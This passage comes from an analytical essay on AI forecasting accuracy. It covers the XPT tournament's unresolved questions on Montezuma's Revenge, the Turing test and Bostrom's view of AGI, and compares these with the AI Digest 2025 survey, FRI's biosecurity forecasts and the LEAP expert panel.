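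This game is also a rare case where forecasters expected too much of AI. In early 2021, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) asked for the best score by February 2023 from a model with no built-in knowledge of the game. The median forecast was about 1.08 million points. The result was 43,791, at the bottom of the range on the question's chart, which suggests that nobody had beaten the existing record in two years.

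Researchers may have lost interest in the Atari game. One XPT team warned that the question might never resolve if researchers chose a different game, and that is roughly what has happened. In Mollick's February 2026 list, the Atari game was the only part of Metaculus's weak AGI question still outstanding.

Recent results on other games suggest that a general model could now learn this one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, using ARC Prize's standard software for passing the model's notes from one step to the next. In an announcement reproduced in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), ARC Prize reported a score of 99% with different supporting software and said that Astra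 surpassed human performance on 96% of levels.

Astra has also finished a commercial game, the puzzle game *Portal*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the 24-hour run used $571 worth of tokens, the units of text that developers are charged for. Money is not the obstacle, since 100 hours at that rate would cost about $2,400.

Neither result settles the question. Players can take as long as they like between moves in the ARC games, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps. A slow model could manage these if the testers paused the game while it was thinking, and the XPT criterion seems to allow that because it counts the equivalent of real-time play. FRI would also have to decide what "learn" means for a model that has read walkthroughs of the 1984 game. Metaculus's version requires a system to explore all 24 rooms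 using only the screen and the standard controls, but does not clearly exclude a model that already knows the map.

Forecasters on Metaculus have not treated 100 hours as a distant goal. In Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), the community has estimated that AI will learn the game in less than 30 minutes, 1/200 of the 100-hour limit, by April 2026.

This is how the four tests stand in December 2026:

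| Test | What AI systems have done | What nobody appears to have published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Passed as human in five-minute conversations | Repeated passes at two hours against judges trying to expose the machine |
| Questions across many fields | Scored above 90% on MMLU | Little of importance, except perhaps scores in every subject |
| Interview-level APPS problems | Solved much harder contest problems | A current leading model's score on APPS |
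| *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours | Beaten the human baseline with far more practice, and learned other games quickly | A general model's attempt within the limit |

The Turing test is now the main obstacle to resolution. A small team could probably run the APPS and Atari tests on one model within weeks, but a proper Turing test needs trained judges, human contestants, many hours of conversation and a model whose developer allows it to impersonate a person. It is also the only one of the four tests where there is serious doubt that a leading system would pass.

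If no system has passed by 2030, that could therefore be because nobody ran the tests. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a capable system will exist by 2030, but only a one in three chance that anyone would then run all the tests on it. She should expect an 80% chance that the question remains open. If it does, her estimate that a capable system exists should fall only from 60% to 50% (0.4 ÷ 0.8).

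### What Bostrom has said about AGI

Bostrom has not said in his recent public remarks that AGI exists. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that he told *The London Standard* in September 2025 that the world appeared to be "on the track towards" it. He was impressed by the speed of progress, but his phrase presumably means he thinks AGI has not arrived.

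A year later, Bostrom made a claim that readers could easily mistake for an affirmation that AGI exists. NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026) summarises him as saying that AI agents have human-like consciousness "for all practical purposes". But consciousness means having experiences, while AGI refers to the range of things a system can do. An animal can be conscious without being able to write software. FRI would also want Bostrom's own words rather than a news summary.

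International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (November 2026) reported Nick Bostrom's view that advanced AI could eventually help raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years. This prediction is about future systems and does not commit him to any view of present ones.

Henshall (2024), in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, describes the XPT question as whether Bostrom "would affirm the existence of AGI". A plain statement that AGI exists, or that some named system is AGI, would surely count. Vaguer statements would be harder to judge. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this was a claim about how people might later see the moment, and that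 OpenAI had not officially declared that it had built AGI. If Bostrom said the same thing, FRI would find it hard to decide whether it counted, unless it asked him directly.

Observers disagree about whether Astra is AGI. Bauschard calls it "proto-AGI" because he sees major advances in its ability to act and learn but no proof that it reliably matches human ability across real life. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, finds Astra impressive but says that success on ARC's games does not prove AGI. He expects it to struggle with open-ended tasks whose answers are hard to check. Bostrom could side with either Brockman or Marcus without disputing any fact about what Astra can do.

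One XPT team anticipated this, listing "Nick Bostrom Convincing" with slow science and catastrophe among the obstacles that might keep the answer at no.

### The economic questions

AI could raise or lower the three economic measures, and other things affect them too. Labour force participation is the share of working-age people who have a job or are looking for one. Suppose that out of 100 working-age people, 70 have jobs and four are looking, so the rate is 74%. If AI puts ten of the 70 out of work and they all look for new jobs, the rate is still 74%. If five of the ten stop looking, it falls to 69%. Ageing, retirement rules and the cost of childcare can change the rate by as much.

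Software's share of GDP has a different problem, since it measures money rather than usefulness. If AI doubles the amount of software companies sell but cuts its price by 60%, revenue falls by a fifth (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). The share could then shrink even though companies are selling more software. It could also stay flat if AI made the rest of the economy grow equally fast.

Spending on computer research should respond most directly to the AI boom, though much depends on how AI companies are classified. Statisticians might count work on a language model under software or scientific services instead. Official figures for all three measures come out late, so FRI may not be able to score forecasts for 2030 until 2031 or later.

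All three measures bear on whether AI has changed the economy, not on when a system will pass the four tests.

### What each outcome would show

The superforecasters' 90% range for the advanced AI date begins in 2035, and the experts' begins in 2029. If a system passed in 2027 or 2028, the date would be earlier than both ranges, and both groups would have been badly wrong. A date from 2029 to 2034 would be within the experts' range but too early for the superforecasters'.

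Drawing a straight line between the years by which the experts gave advanced AI a 5% and a 50% chance puts their forecast for 2035 at about 21%, compared with the superforecasters' 5%. Its arrival by then would favour the experts' forecast by about 4 to 1, but its absence would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.2 to 1 (95 ÷ 79). Even if it had not arrived by 2046, the experts' median year, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by no more than about 1.5 to 1, because they also gave it about a 25% chance by then.

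The Bostrom question is even more lopsided. Here is how each answer would affect a reader who began with equal confidence in the AI experts' 9% and the superforecasters' 1%:

| Answer in 2030 | Probability at 9% | Probability at 1% | Which forecast it favours | Reader's new confidence in that forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 9% | 1% | 9%, by 9 to 1 | 90% |
| No | 91% | 99% | 1%, by 1.09 to 1 | 52% |

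A yes would shift the reader's probability by 40 percentage points, and a no by about two. She would need about 26 similar, independent questions, all answered no, to cancel a single yes (1.088²⁶ ≈ 9). The two forecasts average a 5% chance of yes, so the answer in 2030 will most likely be no and do little to settle the dispute.

The same imbalance appears with quadratic penalties, where the gap between the two forecasters' penalties is 19 times as large if the answer is yes as if it is no. Over many such questions, a forecast of 9% would score better overall whenever the real chance was above 5%, even though it would score worse on most of them.

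The 9% forecast comes from only five AI experts. If we use the 3% forecast from all experts instead, a yes would favour the experts by 3 to 1, and a no would favour the superforecasters by 1.02 to 1.

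## Whether later forecasts of AI progress were also too low

Both XPT groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored, as forecasters had on language and mathematics in the 2021 contest. Forecasters in both contests made their predictions before ChatGPT was released, but that may not fully explain their errors, because some later forecasts were also too low. A survey about AI in 2025 produced some very accurate forecasts, but AI progress exceeded other forecasts made that year within months.

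### One-year forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI a year later. Most came through its newsletter or its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, about three decades earlier than machine-learning researchers had predicted in 2022.

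Five questions were about benchmarks, and another was about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise as a share of actual rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
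| SWE-bench Verified: real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. A perfect forecast would score 100% in the last column. By that measure, the XPT's AI experts scored about 67% on MATH. The survey's respondents did much better than that on FrontierMath and RE-Bench but worse on Cybench.

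Some of these results are uncertain. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems, and other leading models might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck, because it combined forecasts that were far too low with forecasts that were somewhat too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this was already above the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the earlier respondents' median about 30 points below the eventual result, which means they expected less than a quarter of the rise. It puts the median of those who answered after the announcement about 10 points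 above the result.

The respondents were better at judging their own uncertainty. They could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and an average of 81% of those ranges contained it across the five benchmarks. But only about four in ten respondents gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

On Cybench, some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Others stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. The revenue forecasts were further off. The starting figure was partly out of date, but even tripling a corrected figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. These respondents expected unusually fast progress, so general scepticism about AI cannot explain why their forecasts were too low. They overestimated public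 concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

### Forecasts about AI and biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* contains a forecast that was much further off. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when language models would reach certain abilities that might make an epidemic more likely. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected models to reach this level after 2030. By April 2025, only months after the participants answered, FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that o3 could already do it.

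*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8%. o3 also beat 94% of individual virologists on questions in their specialties.

The participants had misjudged how good models already were, which is a different mistake from misjudging how fast they would improve. This mistake also affected their estimates of risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached abilities such as this one. FRI had presented that condition as hypothetical, but it was true within months.

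AI Digest's respondents also underestimated AI in biology. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had reasoned that a model could not devise a truly new threat, but under OpenAI's standard, a model could also be rated high for giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

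A laboratory trial casts doubt on how much models could help such people at the time. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe how the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to try tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use language models available in summer 2025. FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

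| Group of novices | Median forecast | Superforecasters' median | Virologists' median | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 12% | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

These percentages are consistent with five people out of 76 and four out of 77. A trial that small could not rule out a modest benefit from the models, but the forecasters had expected a large one. They also overestimated the novices who had only the internet, so not all of their error was about AI.

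The specialists were further off than the superforecasters, as with hydrogen and carbon capture in the XPT, although the differences between groups in the trial were not statistically significant. The trial is a reason not to assume forecasters always underestimate AI. They had underestimated what a model could answer on a virology test, but they overestimated what a beginner could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

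### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's main successor to the XPT's AI questions is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. FRI also surveyed 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

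FRI chose most of the experts from defined lists, such as highly cited researchers, staff of leading AI companies and economists who study technology. This makes the panel easier to interpret than the XPT's self-selected applicants. About 28% of the respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people FRI had invited, but giving those respondents less weight barely changed the results. FRI pays participants and awards prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spends 90, whereas the XPT required months of team debate.

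Superforecasters and experts agreed on most questions in 2025. Where they differed, the experts usually expected slightly more progress, as in the XPT. By the April and May 2026 round, superforecasters expected more progress than experts on some questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 a model would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

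The superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI, 2047 compared with 2050. Both dates were forecasts of when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI existed, meaning a system that could outperform a strong professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Those dates are conditional on panellists agreeing before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. On that condition, the experts gave AGI a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of 40% and 60%, so they thought AGI was as likely as not by about 2057.

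Events and published results seem to have done more than the XPT's debates to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. On a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040, the gap between their average forecasts fell from 0.36 points in summer 2025 to 0.17 in spring 2026. Both groups raised their forecasts, the superforecasters by about twice as much.

### LEAP forecasts that events have tested

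The clearest miss so far is on difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, LEAP panellists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

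That score represents five problems out of 15. One reader pointed out that the four leading models had previously solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems that at least one model had solved from three to only five. The advance may therefore have been smaller than the jump in the best score suggests. But FRI's question was about the best score, and FRI says the answer will be at least 33% even if later sets of problems are harder.

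LEAP's first FrontierMath forecast also looks low. In summer 2025, when the best score was 19%, the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. By the end of 2025, the best score was 40.7%, so almost two-fifths of the expected gain had come in about a tenth of the time.

In spring 2026, LEAP panellists forecast the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Developers have since released stronger models, so all three medians will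 probably be too low.

LEAP also asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill, and that question is close to being answered. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many of the superforecasters expected an early date because they thought the test favoured AI by including questions that depend on data and allowing repeated attempts by many systems.

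By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. In a contest with new human forecasts, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but the margin was too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). AI has thus matched superforecasters about two years before they expected it to surpass them, but the evidence does not yet show that their date was too late.

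These early results probably make LEAP's forecasts look worse than they will in the end. A record can only rise, so a forecast of the record in 2030 can prove too low at any time but cannot prove too high until 2030. The same applies to forecasts of when AI will match virologists. The AI Digest survey avoids this bias because all its questions had the same deadline, which has passed.

### What could explain the better forecasts

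The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Forecasters | Time from forecast to result | Error on AI's abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters and recruited experts | Two to three years | Too low on all four questions |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | Self-selected followers of AI | One year | Close on two benchmarks, too high on one, too low on two |
| Biological risk study, 2025 | Biology experts and generalist forecasters | Months | More than five years too late |
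| LEAP programming question, 2025 | Experts, mostly chosen from defined lists | Weeks or months | Forecasts for 2026 and 2030 both too low or already reached |

The shorter horizon could explain much of the difference in error size. If each year's surprises are independent, the typical error grows with the square root of time. XPT participants made their final forecasts about 2.2 years before the end of 2024, so they should have been about 1.5 times as far off as people forecasting one year ahead. The AI experts' median for MATH was 14.8 points too low, which corresponds to about 10 points over one year. AI Digest's respondents missed by an average of 10 points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. The match is partly a coincidence, since a point on one benchmark is not equivalent to a point on another, but it means that the respondents were not necessarily better forecasters.

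Some short-term forecasts were also inaccurate, though. The biology experts' forecasts proved wrong within months, and forecasters in the 2021 contest badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark over less than a year.

Having seen ChatGPT did not prevent low forecasts either. Everyone in the later studies had had at least two years to use it, including the AI Digest respondents who were about 30 points too low on FrontierMath. Recent information about the particular ability seems to have mattered more. The two sets of FrontierMath forecasts came from the same survey, with the same deadline and nearly the same horizon, yet their medians differed by about 40 points. Differences between early and late respondents could explain some of that gap, but the o3 announcement is the obvious cause. It corrected forecasters' beliefs about what AI could already do, and the biology experts had been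 wrong about this too. XPT superforecasters had probably made a similar mistake when their first MATH forecasts took no account of Minerva.

AI Digest's respondents may also have done well because they followed AI closely and were familiar with benchmarks. Their short timelines are an unlikely explanation, since respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Working in AI apparently makes little difference to forecasts, although following test results closely might. LEAP includes many people who build or study AI, and Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

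The available data are not enough to separate the effect of that familiarity from the effects of the shorter horizon and the timing of o3. No group of generalists answered the AI Digest questions under the same conditions, and AI Digest's respondents did not forecast scores two or three years ahead. The five benchmarks also cover a single year and tend to rise together, so they provide much less evidence than five independent tests would. In a year with faster or slower AI progress, the same people using the same methods might have been too low or too high on most of the benchmarks.

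LEAP could distinguish between some of these explanations, because FRI asks the same people about several dates and plans to repeat its questions. If forecasts are accurate one year ahead but too low three years ahead, the longer horizon is the more likely cause, because the panellists made both with the same knowledge of AI.
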